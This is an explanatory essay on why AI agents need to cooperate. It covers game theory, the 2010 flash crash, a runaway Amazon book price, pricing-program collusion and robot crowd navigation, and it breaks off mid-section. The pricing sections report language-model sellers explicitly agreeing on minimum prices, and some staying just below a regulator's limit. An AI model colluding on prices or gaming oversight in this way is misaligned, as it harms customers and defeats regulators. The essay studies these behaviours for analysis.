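# Why AI agents need to cooperate with people and with each other: trading programs, robots, language agents and multimodal agents

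## What cooperation is, and when an agent needs it

An AI agent is a program or machine that pursues a goal and has some freedom to choose its actions. Examples include a trading program that decides when to sell, a delivery robot that picks its own route, and a language model that books a trip after one line of instruction. Each acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. In these examples, the principals are the fund behind the trading program, the hospital that owns the robot, and the traveller.

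An AI agent usually works among people and other agents, whose choices affect how well it can serve its principal. Cooperation means acting so that the parties involved do better together than each would by ignoring the others. It doesn't require goodwill. Two couriers who dislike each other are cooperating if they take turns at a loading bay. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) adds that a worse outcome must have been possible, since otherwise nobody had an opportunity to cooperate or to fail at it.

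The same paper distinguishes two problems that are often confused. Getting a machine to want what its principal wants is a "vertical" problem, usually called alignment. Getting several principals, and the agents that act for them, to deal well with one another is a "horizontal" problem. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one, because agents that faithfully serve rival principals will be rivals too.

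Whether an agent itself needs the skill to cooperate, or rules around it can produce cooperation instead, depends a good deal on the situation. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on one another, offers a compact way to tell situations apart.

### When everyone wants the same thing

Two delivery robots approach each other in a hospital corridor just wide enough for both. Each can keep to its own left or its own right. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they meet on the same side of the corridor and block each other. In the table below, the first number in each cell is robot A's payoff and the second is robot B's.

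| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a common-interest setting, all parties want the same outcome and need only match their actions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two agents who want the same prize do not have a common interest if only one can win it, but do if they are on a team that wins it together or goes without. Human teammates seldom meet this condition, since each may care who scores the winning point. Software agents can meet it easily, because a single principal can give fifty of them exactly the same goal.

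A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party could gain by changing only its own choice. The corridor has two, both-left and both-right, and they are equally good. A convention is one of several equally good ways of acting together, and it works only if everyone follows it. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both conventions.

The existence of two equilibria affects how engineers build agents. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its result whatever the opponent does, so designers can perfect a chess program without knowing whom it will play. An equilibrium strategy in the corridor has no such guarantee. A robot that always keeps left will block an oncoming robot that always keeps right, and testing either robot alone would not reveal a defect.

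If the robots can talk, the problem is nearly solved. One announces "left" and the other follows, and neither has any reason to lie. The problem remains hard when they have no shared channel or no time to use it.

### When interests partly conflict

Most situations are mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Few involve complete harmony or, like chess, total opposition. Dafoe and colleagues draw on a catalogue of the simplest games, in which two players each have two choices and strictly rank the four outcomes. There are 144 distinct games of this kind, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common. Total opposition is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain something by siding together.

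Suppose now that the two robots belong to rival firms and share one charging point. Each robot can cooperate by unplugging after a quick top-up, or it can stay plugged in until its battery is full, which game theorists would call defecting. If both cooperate, both finish their rounds. If only one defects, it does very well while the other runs out of power. If both defect, both spend much of the day waiting to charge.

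| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom will go free by confessing if the other stays silent. If robot B cooperates, robot A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting either way, so it defects. B's payoffs are symmetric, so B defects too, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

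As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) observes, the argument requires each party to know only its own payoffs, and nothing about the other's payoffs or reasoning. Talking doesn't help, because A does better by hogging whether or not B keeps a promise to unplug early.

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known social dilemma, a mixed-motive setting in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all lose if nobody cooperates. Even a small conflict of interest can create one. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole, plus a bonus of 4 for having chosen the lower quality, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an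 agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. If both choose 6, each gets 8, but an agent that drops to 5 gets 9. The same reasoning applies at every step down, so the only equilibrium is quality 0 for both, with a payoff of 2 each. The users get a service of quality 0 even though the agents, like them, care mostly about quality. With a finer scale of qualities, the bonus can be an arbitrarily small share of the stakes and the agents still end up at the lowest quality.

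### Why meeting again changes the answer

Because the charging robots will meet again tomorrow, each can threaten to punish the other for defecting. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever, a rule game theorists call the grim trigger. Whether the threat works depends on how much the next round counts compared with the present one. This weight, *w*, is a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 3 tomorrow is worth 3*w* today, the same payoff the day after is worth 3*w*², and so on.

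If robot A keeps cooperating against a grim-trigger partner, it collects 3 in every round:

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

If it defects today, it collects 5 once. After that B defects forever, A's best reply is to defect as well, and it collects 1 in every later round:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, and so

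*w* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what a robot gains by cheating once, and the bottom is the gap between the cheat's payoff and the payoff under punishment. At *w* = 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and cheating 9. At *w* = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the arrangement fails. A milder punishment raises the threshold. If mutual defection gave 2 instead of 1, the threshold would be (5 − 3) / (5 − 2), or about 0.67. The threat of punishment is also believable, because once B has started to defect, A can do no better than defect in return, so neither has a reason to stop punishing.

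The weight can stand for impatience or for the probability of another round, and the mathematics is the same for both. If it is a probability, 0.5 means that the two robots have an even chance of meeting again. Two machines that share a charger every day easily exceed that chance, but two shopping programs that meet once on a website are unlikely to reach it. The idea that repetition can sustain cooperation is nearly as old as the prisoner's dilemma itself. In early 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, and the players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the results, described the permanent-punishment strategy and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

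In theory, cooperation breaks down if both robots know which round is the last. If that is round 100, they have no later cooperation to protect, so both defect. That leaves nothing to protect in round 99, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people don't behave this way in long games of known length, except in the last few rounds. Machines might behave this way. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that dealings between machines may follow the principles of rational choice more closely than human dealings do, which would leave the machines worse off in this game.

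The threshold also shows only that cooperation can last, not that it will start. Both parties defecting forever is an equilibrium at any weight, and there are countless others between that and full cooperation. The robots therefore face the corridor problem again, because they have to work out which of many stable arrangements they are in. The grim trigger is also brittle, since one robot stuck on the charger through a software fault would end cooperation for good. Tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, is more forgiving, and it won both of the computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Conitzer and Oesterheld still doubt that repetition is a general answer. Some games happen only once (their example is nuclear war), and in a model where news of a defection spreads through a network, a small change in conditions can take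 the population from everyone cooperating to no one cooperating.

### Three ways to fail

Hammond and colleagues name the main ways dealings between agents go wrong. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate between parties who share a goal, as when two people meet in a doorway and keep stepping aside in the same direction. Conflict is a failure to cooperate between parties whose goals differ, as when an automated assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, and other diners cannot get one. Collusion is cooperation, at the expense of others, between parties who ought to compete or act independently, as when two petrol stations on the same road both keep their prices high and drivers pay more.

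They use "conflict" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. The term covers lawsuits and wars, but also any mixed-motive outcome that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. The two robots queueing at the charger are in conflict in this sense, even though they haven't collided.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but they warn that more capable systems may produce worse outcomes in cases of conflict and collusion. The petrol stations, for example, can keep their price high through the same threat worked out above, with "keep the price high" in place of "unplug early". If one undercuts the other today, both earn less from tomorrow on. This calculation leaves out the effect on people outside the arrangement, so an agent that has become good at sustaining cooperation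 has also become good at sustaining collusion, unless something else stops it.

### Four things that help

Dafoe and colleagues list four capabilities that an agent or a group of agents needs to avoid these failures: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

Understanding means taking proper account of what others will do and of the beliefs and preferences behind their actions. Suppose Ana wants to work on a particular research problem, preferably with Ben, and Ben is happy to work on any problem as long as they work on it together. If Ben doesn't know which problem Ana prefers, he may pick a different one, and both end up worse off even though their interests don't conflict.

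Communication can supply such knowledge, and the corridor robots need nothing else. Communication becomes less informative as interests diverge. When two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, a driver would say "I'm not going to swerve" whether or not it was true, so the other driver learns little from it.

Commitment is the power to bind oneself. In the charging game, an unconditional promise to cooperate is worse than useless, because the other robot can then get 5 by defecting. A conditional promise works better. If A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does, then B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, which removes the dilemma even if they meet only once. Conditional commitments are difficult to build alone, which is one reason people sign contracts. They can also do harm, because a device that makes a promise credible will also make a threat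 credible.

Institutions are rules, norms or bodies outside the agents that change what each gains by cooperating. If the hospital fines any robot 3 points for hogging the charger, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, less than the 3 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector earns 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 for cooperating. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other robot does, as it would be with any fine above 2 points. A robot that only maximizes its own score will therefore unplug on time, even if it doesn't understand the other robot, can't communicate with it and ignores the future.

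That is the best case for relying on rules, but somebody still has to notice the hogging, know which robot did it, set the fine high enough and collect it. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. In the corridor, a "keep right" rule needs no fine, since nobody gains by breaking it, but each robot still has to know the rule and recognise when it applies. So even where rules solve most of a cooperation problem, the agent usually has to solve some of it.

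### A short test

Many agents don't need to cooperate. Cooperation becomes an issue only when an agent's result depends on what others choose and the agent can't assume they will behave the same way whatever it does.

A program that searches a finished archive of telescope images for asteroids, deciding for itself which images to examine more closely, doesn't need to cooperate with other parties, because the images don't react to it and nobody is competing for them. Its makers still have to worry about whether it can tell an asteroid from a scratch and whether it does what the astronomers asked.

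A route planner for a single van has to account for other drivers' decisions, because they determine the traffic. But one van barely affects those decisions, so a good forecast is enough. If half the vans in the city use the same planner, it can no longer treat other drivers' decisions as fixed. The planner sends all the vans down the same quiet street, the street fills up, and the forecast is wrong because so many vans acted on it.

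The test wrongly counts one kind of case as needing cooperation. A chess program depends on an opponent who responds to its every move, yet the two have nothing to gain jointly. Such cases are uncommon outside games. A more frequent mistake is probably to test a route planner on one van, correctly conclude that forecasting is enough there, and assume the same will hold once many drivers use it.

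## Trading and pricing programs: crashes, runaway prices and collusion

Programs that trade and set prices were among the first software agents whose results depended heavily on one another's choices. In the early 1990s, before such programs were common, some computer scientists were confident that people should write the rules for how they dealt with each other beforehand. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin argued for this in *Rules of Encounter* (1994). They pictured designers from rival companies agreeing on a protocol, a fixed procedure for making offers and settling deals. Each designer would then build an agent that served only its own company. With a well-chosen protocol, these selfish agents would still reach efficient deals, and none would gain by bluffing.

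One of their examples is a telephone that collects bids from several long-distance carriers before each call. Suppose a call would cost three carriers 18, 20 and 23 cents to carry. If the lowest bidder wins and receives what it bid, the 18-cent carrier wants to bid just under 20, so it has to guess its rivals' costs. If the lowest bidder instead receives the second-lowest bid, that carrier can bid its true cost of 18 cents and collect 20. Bidding higher could only lose it the call, and bidding lower could only win it calls at a loss. Each carrier therefore does best by bidding its true cost whatever the others bid, and its program doesn't have to reason about theirs.

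However, carriers could exploit this rule by colluding. If the two more expensive carriers both bid 40 cents, the winner collects 40 cents instead of 20. Neither has a reason to help the winner this way for a single call, but carriers that bid against each other thousands of times a day could take turns raising their bids for one another. The plan also needed a founding meeting, which real markets seldom had. Companies built their programs separately and connected them to exchanges and online shops that were already running.

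### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010) is the official account of this "flash crash", written by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's executive summary, which describes the collapse almost second by second.

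The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager. Waddell & Reed said that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

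The program's target was to sell 9% of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the same company had combined human traders with programs that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

A rule like this treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and avoid holding much. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In the same few minutes they bought and sold nearly 140,000 contracts. The higher volume made the fund's program sell faster. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, for example, the program sells 1,800 in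 the next. If fast traders pass contracts back and forth until that minute's volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, even though no new investors have arrived to buy and keep them.

The price fell about 3% in four minutes. Then, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. Offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

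At 2:45:28 the exchange's system halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that this safeguard triggers when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points either way. During the halt, traders can submit, change or cancel orders, but no trade goes through. The exchange then finds a new starting price by auction, as it does every morning. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.

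After the halt, the price rose because other sellers eased off and buyers came back, even though the big seller kept selling. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, with some 40,000 to go, and it continued until about 2:51 while the price was climbing fast. The timing suggests that the halt ended the fall, although we can't rule out from a single event that the price had simply become low enough to attract buyers.

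Pauses did harm in a second crisis, which hit individual shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had built automatic stops into their systems, and the fall in the E-mini set off many of them at around 2:45. Staff then had to decide whether the price data were faulty, how much risk their firm could bear, and whether the exchanges might later cancel trades and leave it exposed. A significant number of firms withdrew altogether. Each decision may have been prudent for the firm, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. Orders to sell at whatever price was available then met placeholder quotes, which dealers post far from the real price only to satisfy a duty to quote. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled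 them after the close. The earlier halt had given buyers time to return because it stopped everyone at once, but these firms stopped one by one and removed buyers that the rest of the market was relying on.

People disagree about how much the fund's program was to blame. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, who ran the market-data firm Nanex, called the program a red herring. Nanex also argued that it never placed orders that would execute immediately, but Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later analysis that found half of its orders were of that kind. Their own study used records of every E-mini account over four days, and found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling was related to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. It also found that these traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts,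 while 75,000 were for sale. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by getting their trades in ahead of everyone else's.

So the fast traders' programs did not obviously malfunction. They traded as they did every day, but on other days outside buyers soon wanted the contracts. For cooperation among the programs to have prevented the crash, each firm would have had to keep buying at a growing loss and trust its rivals to do the same, and even then they probably would not have bought enough. The trading halt did not require firms to trust each other or understand each other's strategies. Regulators also favored halts, and after a preliminary report in May, the SEC announced automatic ones, known as circuit breakers, for every share in the S&P 500.

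### The $23 million textbook

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, from the sellers profnath and bordeebook, at more than a million dollars each.

Eisen worked out the cause by watching the page, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The table below starts from profnath's price on the first day and applies the two multipliers in turn.

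| | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First day | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| profnath undercuts | $2,194,440 | $2,198,177 |
| bordeebook marks up | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| profnath undercuts | $2,783,492 | $2,788,232 |
| bordeebook marks up | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

On the second day, Eisen saw two prices of nearly $2.8 million, less than $5,000 apart. Later that day he saw a price of $3,536,675.57, which is within two dollars of the last figure in the table.

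One full round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so prices rose by nearly 27% a day and doubled in just under three days. Eight more rounds raised the price from $3.54 million to its peak of about $23.7 million on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. If the spiral began at similar prices, it had run for about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, before anyone stepped in.

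Each rule makes some sense on its own. The first seller probably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. Eisen guessed that the second had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order. It would then have had to buy the book from somebody else, so it needed a margin over the other seller's price. Together, though, the rules make prices rise without limit if the product of their multipliers is above 1, and fall if it is below 1. Two sellers who both used 0.9983 would lower their prices by about 0.3% a round until one of them reached a minimum price. To stop prices from rising, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21%.

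Testing either program against a fixed price would not have revealed the spiral. Hammond and colleagues have the same worry about newer systems, which companies develop and test in isolation even though the systems will interact in use. In this case, though, either seller could have stopped the spiral without cooperating with the other or even knowing that the other existed. As Eisen pointed out, neither program had a built-in sanity check. A line of code in either one that refused to list the book above $500 would have been enough, and each seller had a selfish reason to include it, because a textbook priced at a million dollars doesn't sell.

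### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The two booksellers gained nothing from their high prices. The problem is more serious when high prices are profitable, because neither seller has a reason to lower them.

The best-known demonstration of collusion between pricing programs is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello. They put two pricing programs in a simulated market and let each learn by trial and error. The programs could not send messages, and nobody told them to collude.

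Each program used Q-learning, one of the simplest learning methods, which amounts to filling in a table. A row stands for a situation, in this case the prices that both sellers charged in the last round. A column stands for a price the program could charge now. The cell where they meet holds an estimate of all the profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. After every round the program corrects one cell:

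new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this round + *w* × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate *α* sets how much one round can shift an estimate, and *w* is the weight on the next round, as in the charging-point example. Suppose the old estimate is 50, the round brings a profit of 4, the best estimate for the next situation is 60, *w* is 0.95 and *α* is 0.1. The bracket comes to 4 + 0.95 × 60 = 61, so the new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 61 = 51.1. At first the program often picks prices at random to see what happens. Over time it does this less often and instead charges the price with the highest estimate.

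The economists compared the sellers' profits with two benchmarks, the profit under ordinary competition (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) and the profit if both sellers acted as one monopolist.

*Δ* = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A *Δ* of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. If competition would yield a profit of 20, monopoly would yield 30 and the programs earn 28, then *Δ* is 0.8. In the experiments, *Δ* was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. It fell with more sellers, to about 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

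High profits alone would not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn how to compete. So the economists waited until learning had settled and then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its price too. Both prices stayed low for a few rounds and then climbed back to their earlier levels, and the program that had cut first ended up worse off than if it had left its price alone. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes the outcome as high prices backed by the mutual threat of a price war. The threat of retaliation also keeps the charging robots cooperating. Unlike the robots, the pricing programs resume cooperating after a few rounds, and their cooperation harms customers.

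There are good practical reasons to doubt that pricing programs would learn to collude this way in real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. A shop that changed its prices once a day would wait centuries, lose money on random prices in the meantime, and be easy to exploit for any competitor that understood what it was doing. Each program also learned against a copy of itself, while a real rival might use a quite different method. In later simulations, similar collusion occurred even when sellers couldn't see each other's prices. But in simulated auctions, learning programs have colluded only under particular conditions.

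Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied a real market, German petrol stations, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first circulated in 2020. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. The economists inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a jump in how often a station changed its price. In the 2020 version, stations that adopted the software raised their margins by 9% on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, and rose by 28% when both did.

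That pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone, because software that predicted demand well should also have helped a station with no local rival, or one whose rival had not adopted it. The rise also took about a year to appear after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. But the economists had to guess which stations used the software and could not examine how it worked, so they could show that competition weakened but not how.

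High prices may not even require retaliation. The blog post *More on algorithmic culture* quotes the abstract of a theoretical paper on a market where one seller uses a standard type of learning algorithm, which in the long run earns at least nearly as much as any fixed price would have. If the other seller then picks the pricing policy that earns it the most, prices end up close to monopoly level, even if that policy never reacts to the first seller. A small example shows how this could happen. Customers buy from the cheaper seller, the goods cost nothing to make, and prices are whole dollars. The second seller tosses a coin each round to decide whether to charge $10 or $5. The learner would always make the sale at $4, earning $4 a round, but at $9 it would make the sale half the time and earn $4.50 on average. No other price earns more, so it learns to charge $9. Customers then pay $9 half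 the time and $5 the other half, whereas competition would have pushed prices towards $1. The second seller earns $2.50 a round on average without threatening to retaliate. If it charged a steady $8 instead, the learner would move to $7 and the two sellers would start undercutting each other.

The computer scientist Aaron Roth, who worked on this result, told Quanta Magazine that it is "hard to figure out what to rule out". A regulator could ban programs that punish price cuts, but neither program in the example punishes them.

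### Language models as sellers

Language models weaken the objection about slow learning, because they start with a great deal of knowledge about markets. Economists have run a version of the Calvano experiment in which commercial language models set the prices. They instructed each model in everyday language to maximise long-run profit, without saying how. They gave the models the results of earlier rounds but not the formula that linked prices to sales. Prices again settled above the competitive level, without the long training that Q-learning needs. In another simulated market with two sellers, results depended partly on whether the simulation ran in English or Portuguese.

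When the models can talk to each other, their messages are explicit about fixing prices. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, one seller built on DeepSeek R1 proposed a minimum price to the others and added: "Avoid undercutting. Align for mutual gain."

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game between three to eight agents built on the company's Claude models. Each agent sold goods that it bought at the same wholesale price of 10, and tried to maximise its own profit. The game followed the Bertrand model of competition, in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. In a single round of such a game, sellers with equal costs should undercut each other until almost no margin is left.

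With more sellers, collusion should become harder. Suppose *n* sellers charge the same high price and split a total profit of *m* per round, so that each gets *m*/*n*. A seller that undercuts by a penny takes nearly all of *m* once. If the others then cut their prices to cost for good, it earns nothing afterwards. Staying in line is at least as good when

(*m*/*n*) / (1 − *w*) ≥ *m*, which gives *w* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

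Two sellers need to put a weight of at least 0.5 on the future, three need 0.67 and eight need 0.875. So eight sellers have to care a lot about later rounds, or reason differently from how this calculation assumes.

When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Anthropic then removed every direct channel, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, which they could see on a public board.

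Anthropic also calls this second result collusion, but the evidence for it is thinner. Sellers with equal costs would charge the same price under perfect competition too, so the case for collusion depends on how far the matched price was above 10. Anthropic doesn't report that or the number of runs. It also doesn't describe a test like Calvano's, in which the experimenters force one seller to undercut and watch how the others respond. The agents may have matched prices without any threat of punishment. Anthropic also points out in the study that copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so eight copies of Claude that each work out a sensible price from the same board could easily arrive at the same one. If that price is high, customers would be no better off than under a cartel, and the problem would be harder to prevent because there would be no messages or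 punishments to detect.

### What the law covers

Competition law mainly targets agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbids agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. A seller who watches a rival's price and matches it, with no understanding between the two, breaks neither law. For that reason, the Q-learning programs would probably be lawful, however high their profits.

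Using an algorithm to set prices is no defence when competitors have agreed to coordinate them. In 2015 the US Department of Justice prosecuted an online poster seller who had made such an agreement. Cases in which competitors use the same pricing software have been harder to decide. In 2024 the department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords partly on the basis of their confidential data, and a settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict the use of such data. In August 2025, however, a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, holding that the licences did not in themselves restrain competition.

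Two state laws in force in 2026 go further. New York forbids landlords to set rents with software that coordinates prices among them. California forbids anyone to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy. The term covers software that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. California also forbids coercing others into adopting such an algorithm's prices.

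These laws suit a shared rent-setting service better than they suit two shops that separately ask the same general-purpose language model what to charge. The model might count as a common pricing algorithm if it looks at competitors' prices, but a prosecutor would still need to show a conspiracy or coercion, and there may be none. A legislature could ban the high price itself rather than the agreement, but then someone would have to decide what the competitive price would have been. An experimenter knows that price because she designed the simulated market, whereas a regulator of petrol stations has to estimate it.

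Even with the right number, enforcement may not work the same way on every agent. *Oversight is Not Compliance* tested three forms of intervention on pairs of sellers built on language models. In one, the regulator only kept a log. In another, it could make a seller revise its price once, and in the strictest, it could veto the price. The veto brought sellers built on Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. For DeepSeek-Chat V3, the single revision worked better and pushed prices below that level. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under every intervention. In their notes, the GPT-5.4 mini sellers treated the regulator's limit as something to stay just short of, while the Claude Sonnet 4 sellers treated it as something they had discovered about the market themselves. A rule tuned on one company's model could therefore fail on another company's model, or on the same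 company's next version.

### Whether these agents should cooperate more

The flash crash and the runaway textbook price show that programs which look harmless separately can do damage together. People often cite them as evidence that agents need to be able to cooperate, but they don't show that the programs should have been more cooperative. The exchange's trading halt dealt with the crash, and a price ceiling would have dealt with the textbook. Neither measure requires an agent to model anyone else's intentions. Hammond and colleagues advise people who work on AI agents to learn from the regulation of financial markets, and the halt is a good reason to do so.

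The 2010 crash is also a favourable case for outside rules, because all E-mini trading ran through one exchange, which could see every order and halt it all at once. Thousands of web shops have no central body that can do this. Even in 2010, individual shares, which traded on many exchanges and through private dealers, fared worse than the E-mini. Where no single body can act for everyone, the outcome depends more on how each agent behaves when the others are in trouble, and the firms that switched off their share-trading systems at 2:45 behaved badly by that standard, even if none of them could have done much better alone.

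In the pricing experiments, the sellers already cooperate well with each other, and customers pay higher prices as a result. Getting an agent to take account of those customers might be easier with a language model than with a Q-learning table. An agent that receives a message proposing a minimum price can refuse and tell its principal, who has an interest in knowing because price-fixing can bring heavy fines. A company could train or instruct its agents to do this today. Silent matching is harder to address, because an agent that sees a rival's price of 14 on a public board and also charges 14 has received no proposal to refuse. Asking it to charge less also means asking it to earn less for the shop that deployed it.

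## Cars and robots among people

A robot in a crowd has to find its way while people move, partly in response to it. A trading halt ended the flash crash, but nobody can stop everyone in a room while a robot works out a route. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) traces attempts to navigate among people back to the late 1990s, when robots guided visitors around museums in Bonn and Washington. More than a decade later, robots still got stuck in busy places, and better forecasts of where each person was heading did not solve the problem.

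### The freezing robot problem

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how a robot's planning program classifies every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough. The robot then stops or swerves needlessly, even though a usable path usually exists.

The standard planner predicts each pedestrian separately. It assumes that a person will keep roughly the same speed, with some random variation, and marks off the area where they might be at each later moment. This area grows as the planner looks further ahead, because no new measurement arrives to shrink it. Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot with 1.5 metres of clear space between them, and the robot needs 0.7 metres to pass. If the planner's uncertainty about each person's position spreads sideways by 0.2 metres per second, the gap it can count on after *t* seconds is 1.5 − 0.4*t*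 metres. After two seconds, that gap is too narrow. If the robot will meet them in four seconds, the planner finds no gap, although both people may walk straight and leave plenty of room.

Engineers tried to reduce the uncertainty. Some built more accurate models of how individuals walk. Others held the uncertainty at a fixed low level, reasoning that the robot would soon get new measurements and plan again. Both approaches work in a sparse crowd.

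Trautman shows that even perfect predictions would not be enough to get a robot through a crowd. If the planner predicts exactly where two people will walk, and they will be half a metre apart, the robot still can't fit between them. Each additional person's path takes up some of the fixed floor area, so the robot's best remaining route gets worse as the crowd grows. In one test run, the planner's predictions didn't include anyone making room, and the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of the way.

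People get through such crowds because they adjust to each other. Two friends walking shoulder to shoulder will usually drift apart when they see someone coming. Trautman's method therefore predicts everyone's paths together and includes the robot as one more member of the crowd. Each combination of paths starts with a probability based on the separate predictions. The planner then multiplies this by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment, which depends on the distance *d* between them:

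1 − *α* e^(−*d*²/2*h*²)

The constants *α* and *h* set how strongly people avoid each other and from how far away. With *α* = 0.99 and *h* = 0.5 metres, the factor is 0.01 if two paths coincide, 0.40 if they are half a metre apart and 0.87 if they are a metre apart.

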